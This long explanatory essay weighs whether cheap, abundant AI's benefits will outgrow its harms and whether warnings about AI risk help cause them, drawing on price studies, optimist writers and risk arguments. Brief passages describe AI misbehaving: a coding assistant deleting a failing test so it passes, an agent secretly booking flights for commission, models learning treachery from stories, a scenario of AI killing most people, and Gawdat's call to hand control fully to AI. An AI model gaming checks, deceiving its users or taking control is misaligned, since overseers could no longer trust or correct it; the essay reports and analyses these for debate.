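# Can Abundant Artificial Intelligence Outpace Its Own Harms, and Does Fighting the Risks Feed Them?

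## The two claims and the words needed to discuss them

The debate about abundant artificial intelligence (AI) concerns what happens once computers can do most kinds of reasoning at very low cost. Economists, AI developers, security researchers and philosophers all take part, and two claims recur in their arguments. The first is a forecast that the benefits of cheap AI will outpace its harms. The second is a causal claim that working against the risks of AI, or even talking about them, helps to bring them about. People tend to accept or reject the two together, although neither implies the other.

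Three people might have different views of an AI system that designs proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. The first expects thousands of laboratories to use it for vaccines and cancer drugs, and expects those benefits to far exceed the harm done by a few malicious users. The second thinks that much of the danger comes from dwelling on it. In this person's view, attackers get ideas from years of articles about AI-built plagues, and the same articles convince governments that a rival is arming and lead to rules that keep the tool from people who would have made the vaccines. The third doesn't dispute the value of the vaccines, but thinks that some attacker will eventually succeed whatever anyone does, and that one success may be enough.

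Both claims need to be more precise before anyone can test them. The forecast depends on how much precaution it assumes. If an optimist expects benefits to exceed harms because companies test their models and laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, the forecast doesn't justify dropping either precaution. The causal claim has to be about the net effect of warnings and controls. Almost everybody grants that some warnings backfire, but that matters for policy only if the warnings and controls do more damage than they prevent.

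Four imaginary people show that the claims are independent. A software founder believes both that AI will cure diseases faster than it causes trouble and that frightened legislators are the main obstacle. An aviation engineer accepts the forecast but rejects the causal claim. Flying became safe because investigators dwelt on every crash, and she expects AI's benefits to outpace its harms because people worry about AI in the same way. A historian of nuclear weapons expects the harms to outpace the benefits and partly blames the warnings, from which generals learned that whoever builds the strongest system first will dominate everyone else. A virologist rejects both claims. She expects the harms to grow faster than the cures and thinks only more warnings and stricter controls could change that.

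All four people hold consistent views. The founder and the engineer expect the same future but would respond to it in opposite ways. The founder and the historian would both tone down the warnings, though they expect opposite futures. Evidence for one claim also does not settle the other. A count of cures and attacks would not show whether warnings increased the number of attacks, and proof that a warning started an arms race would not show whether the benefits still outweighed the harms.

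The causal claim also has two versions. In the first, warnings influence people, who act on a prediction and so make it come true (a self-fulfilling prophecy). In the second, warnings influence the AI systems themselves. Understanding this version requires knowing roughly how developers make a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It learns, for example, that "Paris" probably comes after "the capital of France is". Post-training covers the later stages, which teach the model how to behave and carry out tasks. For instance, people might compare two answers to a medical question, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the one they preferred. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, as when a programming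 assistant told to make a failing test pass deletes the test. The worry about machines is that stories of treacherous AI enter the pretraining text, the model learns to act like the characters in them, and post-training fails to remove this tendency, which leaves the model misaligned. Researchers have begun to run experiments to test this.

### What the falling price of AI measures

Abundance of intelligence means that machine reasoning is so cheap and plentiful that it no longer limits what people can attempt. For example, a patient could order a survey of every paper on a rare disease without thinking about the cost. No statistic measures this abundance directly, and the nearest substitute is the price of a fixed level of capability. Analysts choose a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, then track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it over time.

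AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. GPT-4, which OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) released in March 2023, cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% on the same questions and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI, a research organization that compiled these prices, estimates that the price of matching GPT-4 on that test fell 40-fold a year. Its estimates for other tests and performance levels range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and it cautions that the steepest falls were also the most recent, so they may not last.

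The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of an answer because newer models use more tokens, many of them by writing out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they reply. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, far below the top of Epoch's range. The cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because those models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. On the PhD-level science questions, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. The claim that AI is getting cheaper is therefore true of capabilities that already exist, but it has not been true of the best capability on sale.

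Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI updated the fixed-capability estimate in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026). According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they too counted the tokens that models consume. They used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and game puzzles, and found that the cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 model reached one score on the science test in 2025 at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched it for $0.0004. The cost falls by 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. This may be because sellers charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up, though Emberson and Roodman did not test that explanation.

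Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Emberson and Roodman follow an imaginary buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, whereas Zhu built an index for the whole market, like the quality-adjusted indices that economists build for computers. The index uses a regression of list price on estimated capability, covering every model on sale, to measure how prices change each month at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. It fell in jumps, when new models entered the market at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although the margin of error for those months allows for a moderate rise or fall. Pricing the whole market does not explain most of the gap between the two studies. Zhu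 also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price per token fell by only about 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level, compared with 92% for a 13-fold fall. Zhu notes that the faster estimates come from other periods and capability thresholds, which may account for part of the difference.

Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Six of the benchmarks show signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Without those six, the central estimate drops to about 29% a year, and the interval then includes the possibility of no decline. Zhu could not tell whether the price per completed task rose or fell. The token counts came from a single round of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's result. The study therefore neither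 confirms nor refutes the 13-fold figure.

Prices are hardest to determine for agents, AI systems that carry out many-step jobs such as repairing software. An agent repeatedly feeds the material it has gathered back into the model, so a job costs far more than a chat. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use differed widely between problems and between runs, and that using more tokens did not improve success. More encouragingly, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports that the longer jobs agents do finish have not become more expensive relative to human labor. It adds that agents fail far more of the long jobs and probably succeed on those that happen to be cheap.

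It seems safe to conclude that a fixed level of test performance has become cheaper very quickly, though nobody knows the rate to within a factor of several. Supply is growing too. In October 2026, Epoch AI argued that the computing capacity now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

It is less clear how much useful work all this produces. In a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong describes trying six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. Cheaper capability also does not guarantee lower prices for users or wider access, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out, and a country's gains from it depend on its skills, infrastructure and institutions.

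For the dispute over benefits and harms, the largest gap in the price figures is that they don't show what the tokens are used for. Drafting a fraudulent email costs the same per token as drafting a grant application. The figures do suggest that a new capability, dangerous or not, starts out expensive and in few hands, and that far more people can afford it after a year or two. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two, which leaves only a little time to prepare.

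### Three meanings of "outpace"

In everyday speech, benefits outpace harms when the good adds up to more than the bad. If an AI system finds ten thousand tumors that doctors would have missed but misses two hundred they would have found, patients as a group are better off. Cost-benefit analysis works this way, and so do most lists of what AI has done for medicine or science.

A claim that AI's benefits are growing faster than its harms is different from a claim that they are larger. Suppose that AI does 100 units of good this year and 10 units of harm, and that the good grows by 5% a year and the harm by 10%. The harm grows at a higher rate throughout but doesn't overtake the good for about fifty years. If the starting amounts and growth rates were swapped, an industry that does far more harm than good today could truthfully say that its benefits are growing at a higher rate.

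The word can also mean that protection keeps up well enough to hold harm below a level from which there is no recovery. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic with no survivors would be an example. The 2008 financial crisis did great damage but was not an example, because economies recovered.

Nobody can rule out such a catastrophe, so researchers work with a hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year leaves a 37% chance of getting through a century, and the chance keeps shrinking toward zero after that. If the rate starts at 1% but halves every ten years, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 82%. Under this meaning, much depends on whether and how soon the hazard rate falls, and the yearly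 surplus of good over harm does not enter the calculation.

A world can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the benefits of AI could exceed its harms by more each year until a catastrophe occurs. AI could also never cause a catastrophe and still leave the world worse off through fraud, surveillance and lost livelihoods.

Much of the disagreement comes from switching between the meanings mid-argument. An optimist cites new drugs, which bear on the total, or falling prices, which bear at most on growth, and concludes that extinction is not a worry. A risk researcher cites a hazard rate and concludes that the world would be better off without AI. That is a claim about totals, and it also requires judging how much the benefits are worth and what would happen without them. The enthusiast for the protein designer and the person who expects an attack to get through could agree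 on the likely number of vaccines and attacks and still disagree, because the second is asking whether anyone could recover from the worst of those attacks, which can't be determined from the enthusiast's total.

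## The case that benefits will outgrow the harms

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, wrote the best-known statement of the optimist case, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He starts from research linking higher intelligence to better results in school, work, health and most other parts of life, and he credits human intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. AI would add to that intelligence, so he expects it to improve everything that intelligence has already improved. He calls spreading AI a moral obligation and promises, among other things, that every child will have a tutor with unlimited patience and knowledge, as Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune.

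In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes that ideas and energy have long been the main limits on human progress and that both will become abundant in the 2030s. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall toward the cost of electricity as robots take over building data centers. In *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), he writes that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, but that a shortage of computers would force a choice between the two. He wants a factory that produces a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

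Altman attaches conditions that his admirers often leave out. He says abundant intelligence and energy can "theoretically" bring everything else within reach, but only with good governance. He also wants developers to solve the alignment problem first, which means making AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, cheap and widely available. He expects some things to go badly wrong along the way and trusts society to adapt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. The two men mostly disagree about how hard alignment is, since Altman doesn't promise safety without it.

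The physicist David Deutsch gives the case a philosophical basis. Quillette (2019) summarizes his view as holding that people with the right knowledge can bring about any physical change that the laws of physics allow, so all evils come from a lack of knowledge. *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, presents optimism primarily as a way to explain failure, not as a prophecy of success. On this view, if doctors fail to cure a disease, it is because they did not know enough in time, not because nature made the disease incurable.

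Two more writers answer the warnings directly. Ben Goertzel has worked for decades on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability. His *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* replies to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Goertzel thinks that greater intelligence tends to bring wider compassion, and that AI is safer when many people build and govern it in the open. The entrepreneur Stephen Messer makes a more sweeping claim in *The death of humanity* (2026). He predicts the most magical period any generation has lived through, "if we do not screw it up".

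The argument seems to rest on four premises, though none of these writers sets it out step by step. The premises are that intelligence helps produce every remedy, including remedies for AI's own harms; that people with good aims outnumber people with bad ones; that richer societies are safer; and that past predictions that technology would ruin the world have failed. If all four hold, cheap AI helps people with good aims more than people with bad ones, and today's warnings about AI deserve about as much belief as those earlier predictions.

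### Intelligence as an input to every remedy

Better reasoning seems likely to help solve almost any problem, including those AI creates. Andreessen's example is faked video, which he proposes to counter with cryptographic signatures that let viewers check where a recording came from. But his evidence is mostly about individuals. People who reason well may earn more partly because others reason less well, and that part of the advantage disappears when everyone gets the same help. Nobody in this debate disputes that average income has risen since antiquity, but his 10,000-fold figure is far above economic historians' usual estimates, which imply an increase of some tens of times.

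The more serious problem is that intelligence also contributes to harm. A critic who signs as AJ objects, in margin notes on Andreessen's essay, that the same science and mathematics also produced instruments of destruction, and that any list looks good if it contains only successes. Andreessen partly concedes this. He dismisses four common fears about AI but accepts a fifth, that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. The premise is therefore true but doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. The optimist must also show that intelligence will help the remedies more than the harms, or help them sooner.

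Deutsch's own wording allows for solutions that arrive too late. Researchers identified HIV in 1983, but doctors had no effective combination of drugs until 1996. The problem was soluble, as he would expect, but the solution did not come in time for the people who died in between. Survivors could still use it, whereas a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to use a later remedy. Human extinction would therefore be consistent with Deutsch's principle, as one more failure to know enough in time. Deutsch and Rees (2015) debated the point in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees shared much of Deutsch's confidence in technology but was pessimistic about politics, and so about whether people would use what they knew.

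Remedies also need more than reasoning. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, argues that any intelligent system is limited by its need for knowledge that only observation and experiment can provide. Alexander quotes this argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* to rebut it. Pinker uses it against the idea of an all-powerful machine, but it applies equally to cures. Anyone who relies on slow experiments to keep dangerous AI in check should therefore expect them to slow the benefits too. An AI system might propose a cancer drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to wait years to learn whether patients who took it lived longer. Attackers don't have to prove that a product is safe, although they too need laboratory skill and can't test their work openly.

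### Whose aims AI will serve

The optimists rarely argue that good people outnumber bad ones, but they depend on this premise whenever they say that AI will be safe in everyone's hands. Andreessen expects AI to help the people whose job is to prevent attacks as much as it helps the attackers. Altman relies on the collective will and wisdom of users. The premise helps support the claim that total benefits will exceed total harms. If a thousand people use a chatbot to study for every one who uses it to cheat a pensioner, the benefits probably outweigh the harms.

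A well-meaning majority offers much less protection against a catastrophe. Suppose that one person in a million would kill as many people as possible if they could, and that AI gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. In a world of 8 billion people, there would be 8,000 attempts and about a 55% chance that at least one succeeds. These numbers are invented, but they show why outnumbering the attackers by 999,999 to one doesn't help unless well-meaning people lower the odds of each attempt or limit the damage afterwards. Whether cheap AI helps them do so depends on how it affects offense and defense, which we can't tell from the size of the majority.

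Andreessen does not rely on well-intentioned people being the majority when he discusses states. He calls Chinese dominance in AI the single greatest risk and wants the United States to win the race. Yet he also argues that nobody can stop AI from spreading, because it consists of mathematics and code. If that is right, an American lead would not keep AI out of the Chinese government's hands. His argument would then be about which government is stronger, which has little to do with most people's good intentions.

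The premise also leaves out the aims AI systems might have. Andreessen thinks they have none, writing that AI is not alive and will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. But an AI system could be misaligned without being alive, just as a chess program pursues checkmate without being alive. Altman considers social media feeds an existing case of misalignment, because they exploit people's short-term preferences in ways that go against their long-term ones. He warns that a small misalignment could do great damage when hundreds of millions of people use the same system.

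Goertzel argues that we should expect AI to have good aims. He grants in theory the view of Yudkowsky and others that intelligence and values are independent, so that a very capable mind could have almost any goal, but he thinks real minds are different. He argues that mammals are both more intelligent and more caring than reptiles, and that humans extend compassion further than most mammals do. He also expects developers to make "mind children" that start with some version of human values, rather than pick a mind at random from all possible minds. Training can already shape the values of language models to a degree.

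The pattern in the comparison with animals has another explanation. Mammals feed and protect their young, so evolution could have favored warmth in them regardless of their intelligence. An AI system has no such ancestry, so its values would depend on its training. Goertzel's point about mind children is stronger because it addresses the argument from random minds, but it doesn't establish how closely the values an AI learns in training match the ones its developers intended. He acknowledges that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause extinction, and he expects a dangerous transition in which jobs vanish faster than new ones appear and poor countries cannot afford to support the unemployed. He fears terrorism and fascist crackdowns in that period, long before any superintelligence.

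### Gawdat's dystopia before abundance

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's lab for experimental projects, also expects abundance, but only after 12 to 15 bad years. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he says the decline will clearly start in 2027. He used to think that people could change course in time, but he now considers a short-term dystopia inescapable.

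Gawdat argues that every technology magnifies what people already do, as a car magnifies walking. AI is arriving while its owners compete for money and power, so he says it will magnify that competition. Whoever gets AGI first will want to keep it from everyone else. Meanwhile, cheap tools spread power to the weak. Yemen's Houthi forces, for example, can send a $3,000 drone against warships or aircraft worth hundreds of millions. In his account, people at the top feel threatened from every side and respond with surveillance and forced compliance, and everyone loses freedom. Jobs disappear at the same time. Gawdat says his own small startup would once have needed 350 developers. He argues that new businesses built on human contact won't absorb displaced workers, because those businesses need customers who have jobs.

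He expects relief when humans hand control to AI completely, which he calls "our salvation". He considers human stupidity a greater danger than machine intelligence.

Gawdat therefore rejects the premise about good people, since a kind majority can't do much if a few owners control the tools. But he accepts the hope about intelligence in its most extreme form. These two positions are hard to reconcile. If AI serves its owners' greed for 15 years, there has to be some reason it would stop and serve everyone else instead. Otherwise the handover could make the dystopia permanent.

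His advice for the meantime is to regulate how people use AI and not how it is designed. According to Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027*, he compares AI to a hammer. Nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but can't kill, but the law can punish someone who kills with one. The comparison works for a tool that a person controls, but less well for another of his examples, an AI agent that quietly books a flight on one airline because the booking earns someone a larger commission. The traveler misused nothing, so a law on use would have to cover the agent's design.

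### Whether richer societies are safer

In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti and killed, by most estimates, at least 100,000 people. Six weeks later an earthquake that released about 500 times as much energy struck Chile and killed roughly 500 people. The Haitian earthquake was closer to a capital city, but Chile was also about ten times richer per person and enforced strict building codes.

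Deaths from natural disasters and disease have also fallen over the long run. Our World in Data, a research group that compiles historical statistics, estimates that natural disasters killed around half a million people a year in the 1920s and around 50,000 a year in the 2010s, although the world's population had almost quadrupled. The United Nations estimates that about 9% of children died before the age of five in 1990 and under 4% in 2023. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century and has killed nobody since 1978.

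Wealth paid for much of this, but people also had to prepare for particular dangers. The Bhola cyclone of 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. When Cyclone Amphan hit Bangladesh and India in 2020, fewer than 200 died, because the two governments had moved millions of people out of its path, even though Bangladesh was still fairly poor. The record therefore reflects both growth and precaution, and optimists who cite it against precaution misread it.

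Dangers that come from progress also differ from natural ones, because weapons get stronger as countries get richer and earthquakes do not. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) writes in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* that apocalyptic fears are to be expected once science can conceive of or build weapons of mass destruction at limited cost. Economists have modeled whether extra wealth lowers such risks faster than new technology raises them, but the disaster statistics can't settle that question.

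Averages also hide rare events. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. At the rate of the 2010s, natural disasters would take about 300 years to kill as many. Anyone in 2019 who judged the risk of sudden mass death by the decline in disaster deaths would have missed the danger of a pandemic.

The premise also depends on AI making societies richer and ordinary people sharing the gains. Andreessen gives a standard economic argument that when machines make production cheaper, prices fall, people have money left for other things, and the new demand creates jobs. He argues that wages rise because workers with better tools produce more. He expects the gains to spread because the owners of AI earn most by selling to everyone. If machines replaced all labor, he thinks prices would fall almost to zero.

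That last step is the weakest. Better tools raise workers' earnings only as long as people are needed to use them. If machines did everything at lower cost, the income would go to whoever owned them, and cheap goods would be of limited use to people with nothing to sell. Andreessen's account of past technologies could be correct without covering this case.

Messer reports that unemployment in the United States was 4.5% in August 2026, within the normal range. He cites a paper in which two economists at the AI company Anthropic found no detectable overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, and Danish data on 25,000 employees that suggest the same. These figures count against predictions that mass unemployment would already be here, though they could still hide losses among beginners in a few occupations. They are also a problem for Messer's larger claim. A labor market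 that has barely moved is what one would expect if AI had not yet changed very much, so the figures can't show both that AI is harmless and that it is transforming the economy.

### Predictions that failed

Andreessen writes that every important technology, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic, though he concedes that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. Messer claims that from about 2013 to 2023, pessimists predicted the end of jobs, and that when the jobs survived, the same people switched to predicting the end of humanity.

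Goertzel's recollections don't fit Messer's chronology. He remembers Yudkowsky visiting his company in 2000 to persuade him to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about its safety, and he complains that Yudkowsky has told much the same story for 15 to 20 years. The argument about extinction is older than the job-loss forecasts Messer thinks it replaced, though some commentators may have switched to it when warnings about jobs stopped working.

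Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces the popular fear that technology would destroy civilization to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West expected the next war to do it. The Industrial Revolution and the arrival of trains and electric light had not produced this fear, and worry about running out of coal had stayed among intellectuals. Later fears centered on nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and AI is the latest in the series. Civilization is still here, but the article cautions that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation.

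This history supports the optimists less than a long list of false alarms would suggest. It covers about a century and contains only a handful of separate predictions, some of which were partly right. A few writers between the wars foresaw the mass bombing of cities, and their main error was overestimating its strategic effect, yet a simple tally counts them as failures because civilization survived. The timing is also consistent with Schliesser's explanation, since the fears spread when the weapons did. And a self-defeating prophecy, one that fails because people acted on it in time, does not discredit whoever made it.

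Skeptics about AI's capabilities have made failed forecasts too. The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, reminds Pinker that he doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 how far language models would improve. During the 2022 exchange, critics pointed out that models at the time failed at problems as easy as adding one trophy to two. Later models solved those problems and far harder ones. If failed forecasts discredit people who expect catastrophe, they should also discredit people who expected AI to remain too limited to cause one.

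It is too early to say that the forecasts of extinction have failed. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the probability that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He also quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In one version, an AI system kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Pinker finds this incredible, and he may be right, but that date is still about four years away.

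A deeper objection is that humanity's survival so far can't show whether the danger was small or large. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to write it down, so every such prediction in the history books must have failed.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) calculated the size of the effect from the probability that a catastrophe happens and the probability that observers survive it. If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of striking each of 1,000 planets, and leaves survivors one time in ten, then on average 500 planets are spared and 50 of the other 500 still have inhabitants. Historians on only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, about 9%, would find a catastrophe in their records. If they took that share as the true probability, they would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than five, and the error would be larger for a deadlier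 catastrophe.

Some philosophers think this reasoning ignores evidence. John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, humanity's survival is more likely if the hazard rate is low than if it is high, so survival is some evidence for a low rate. Leslie seems right, at least, that survival has some value as evidence.

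The absence of a catastrophe so far is still weak evidence that the risk is low. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years without a nuclear war between major powers. Even if the probability of such a war had been 3.7% a year, there would have been a one in twenty chance of avoiding one for that long, and at that rate the chance of getting through another century would be about 2%. The record for AI is much shorter. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and even if the probability of a catastrophe were 53% a year, there would be a one in twenty chance of going four years without one. Nobody in this debate proposes a rate that high, but the calculation shows that four years without a catastrophe can rule out very little.

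A long run of recoverable harms is also weak evidence about a harm from which nobody recovers. Learning from accidents, as aviation has done, explains much of the optimists' record, but it requires survivors who can correct the mistake. It also works on the most frequent harms, and an engineered pandemic might have different causes. A thousand deepfake scams that banks and victims recovered from provide almost no information about such a pandemic.

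### The record of 2025 and 2026

If benefits were outgrowing harms, the most recent figures might show it. *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), a company survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit did not rise and stood at 37%. Use spread much faster than reported returns, but the profit question can miss growing benefits. A company already in the 37% might have gained much more than the year before, and competition may have led companies to pass savings on to customers.

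Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found something similar in software. According to an account published by MIT Sloan, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Writing code may no longer be the main obstacle, because people still have to review it, decide what to build and find somebody who wants it. This is a direct test of the idea that intelligence is the limiting input, and in software other inputs seem to become limiting fairly soon.

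Medicine provides a better-documented benefit. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI system sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas. In results published in 2025, screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, in groups of nearly equal size. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Follow-up results published in 2026 showed no more cancers surfacing between screenings in the AI group than in the other. The trial has not shown that AI-supported screening saves lives, which would take longer to establish. The system is also a specialist image reader, so its success is weak evidence about cheap chatbots. But random assignment makes the comparison far more trustworthy than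 a company's account of its own product.

The figures for harm are less reliable. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The count depends on what journalists notice and volunteers submit, and an embarrassing chatbot reply and a death can each count as one incident. More people also used AI that year, so harm per use could have fallen even as the count rose.

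Fraud losses can at least be counted in dollars, but few sources separate out the losses that depended on AI. Gizmodo repeats an estimate from TRM Labs, which tracks cryptocurrency transactions, that crypto scams rose 456% in a year because of AI deepfakes. That percentage means little without the starting amount, and it depends on someone's judgment that deepfakes, rather than ordinary lies or a rising crypto market, caused the increase. The Federal Bureau of Investigation has a firmer total. Victims in the United States reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023, but that figure includes crimes committed without AI.

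Comparing the 456% increase with the 180% increase would be meaningless. Coding activity is an effort, a detected cancer is a step toward an outcome, and a stolen dollar is an outcome for the victim. Adding them up would require deciding how many dollars an early diagnosis is worth and how to count money that a thief gains when a victim loses it. Growth rates don't need a common unit, but they leave out how large each benefit or harm is.

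AI has produced at least one substantial medical benefit under good experimental conditions. In business and software, measured results have grown more slowly than use, which counts against the belief that benefits follow automatically once intelligence is cheap. Reported everyday harms are increasing, but people have so far been able to absorb them. The figures don't show whether total benefits or total harms are growing faster, and they provide almost no information about the hazard rate of an unrecoverable catastrophe.

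None of the figures above is a fair test of the optimists' claim, but a narrower comparison could be. A bank could record how much money its AI tools stopped criminals from taking and how much criminals with AI tools took anyway, measuring both in dollars for the same customers over the same period. This would settle the matter only for one kind of theft.

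## The case that fighting the risks makes them worse

The idea that a warning can cause the thing it warns about is much older than AI. Its usual name comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), in which the American sociologist Robert Merton explained it with a story about an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumor spreads that it is about to fail, and local factory workers line up to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once. The longer the line gets, the more people believe the rumor, and within two days the bank has failed.

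A prophecy fulfills itself only if people behave differently because they believe it, and their new behavior makes the predicted outcome more likely. Merton pointed out that predicting when Halley's comet will return has no effect on the comet. He also described two countries that both believe war is inevitable. Each responds to the other's moves by building up arms and calls this defense, and the buildup eventually helps start the war.

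It is hard to prove that a particular prophecy fulfilled itself. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) suggests asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. A student whose teacher thinks she is gifted may get harder work and do well because of it, but she might have done just as well with a teacher who thought her ordinary. Likewise, studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those caught in the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed had already been weaker than those that survived. Runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but Biggs finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks.

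Merton credited federal deposit insurance and other banking laws with ending the bank panics. Around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 banks a year suspended operations, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the reforms. If Biggs is right, preventing runs can explain only part of that fall, but an insured depositor still has little reason to act on a rumor. Merton's remedy was an institutional control, not keeping quiet about banks, so anyone who uses his idea against controls on AI is opposing the kind of remedy he favored.

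In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite case, the self-defeating prophecy, which he called a "suicidal prophecy". The forecasts that led to the evacuations before Cyclone Amphan are an example. One warning can also have both effects. If the rumor about the bank reaches both the depositors and the central bank, some depositors withdraw cash while the central bank lends the bank more, and the bank's survival depends on which amount is larger.

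The same comparison applies to warnings about AI, which do net harm only if the reactions they provoke add more danger than the precautions they prompt remove. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10% without warnings. If warnings prompt precautions that lower the chance by 4 percentage points and provoke reactions that raise it by 1 point, the chance falls to 7%. A critic could document every one of those reactions and still be wrong to say that the warnings made things worse. If the reactions added 6 points instead, the chance would rise to 12% and the critic would be right.

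Controls, too, must remove more danger than they add, and the danger they add includes deaths that a delayed medicine would have prevented. Nobody has measured either amount for AI. Critics instead offer several explanations of how warnings or controls could add danger.

### Fatalism and backlash

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns against "doomerism" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". He does not explain how it would fulfill itself, but presumably people who think nothing can help will stop trying to prevent it. An engineer who is sure AI will kill everyone within ten years has little reason to spend five years learning to test AI systems for deception.

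Fatalism adds danger only if many people whose work would have helped give up, and the best-known pessimists have not given up. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. They predict that everyone will die if somebody builds such a system with anything like current methods. Because that prediction is conditional, it gives people a reason to act. Only those who expect the catastrophe whatever anyone does are fatalists. Certainty that AI will turn out well could have much the same effect as fatalism, because it also removes the reason to take precautions.

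Amodei also uses "doomerism" to mean thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and he complains about the backlash it provoked. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They borrowed language from religion and science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The issue then became polarized. By 2025 and 2026, he says, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, even though real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

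The timing fits Amodei's explanation, but he offers little other evidence for it. Governments might have turned toward AI's opportunities anyway, as investment grew and elections brought in new leaders. The alarm of 2023 also produced some precautions, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, which has been renamed slightly but still tests new models. To establish that the alarm did net harm, Amodei would have to show that the backlash reduced safety more than such institutions improve it.

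Most of his essay warns about the risks, and he does not argue for saying less about them. One possibility he includes is that science fiction about rebellious AI could lead models trained on it to rebel. He asks readers to imagine a data center that holds the equivalent of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks a competent security official might well call it the most serious threat to national security in a century. He favors limited rules now and stronger ones if evidence of concrete danger appears, partly because regulations often backfire.

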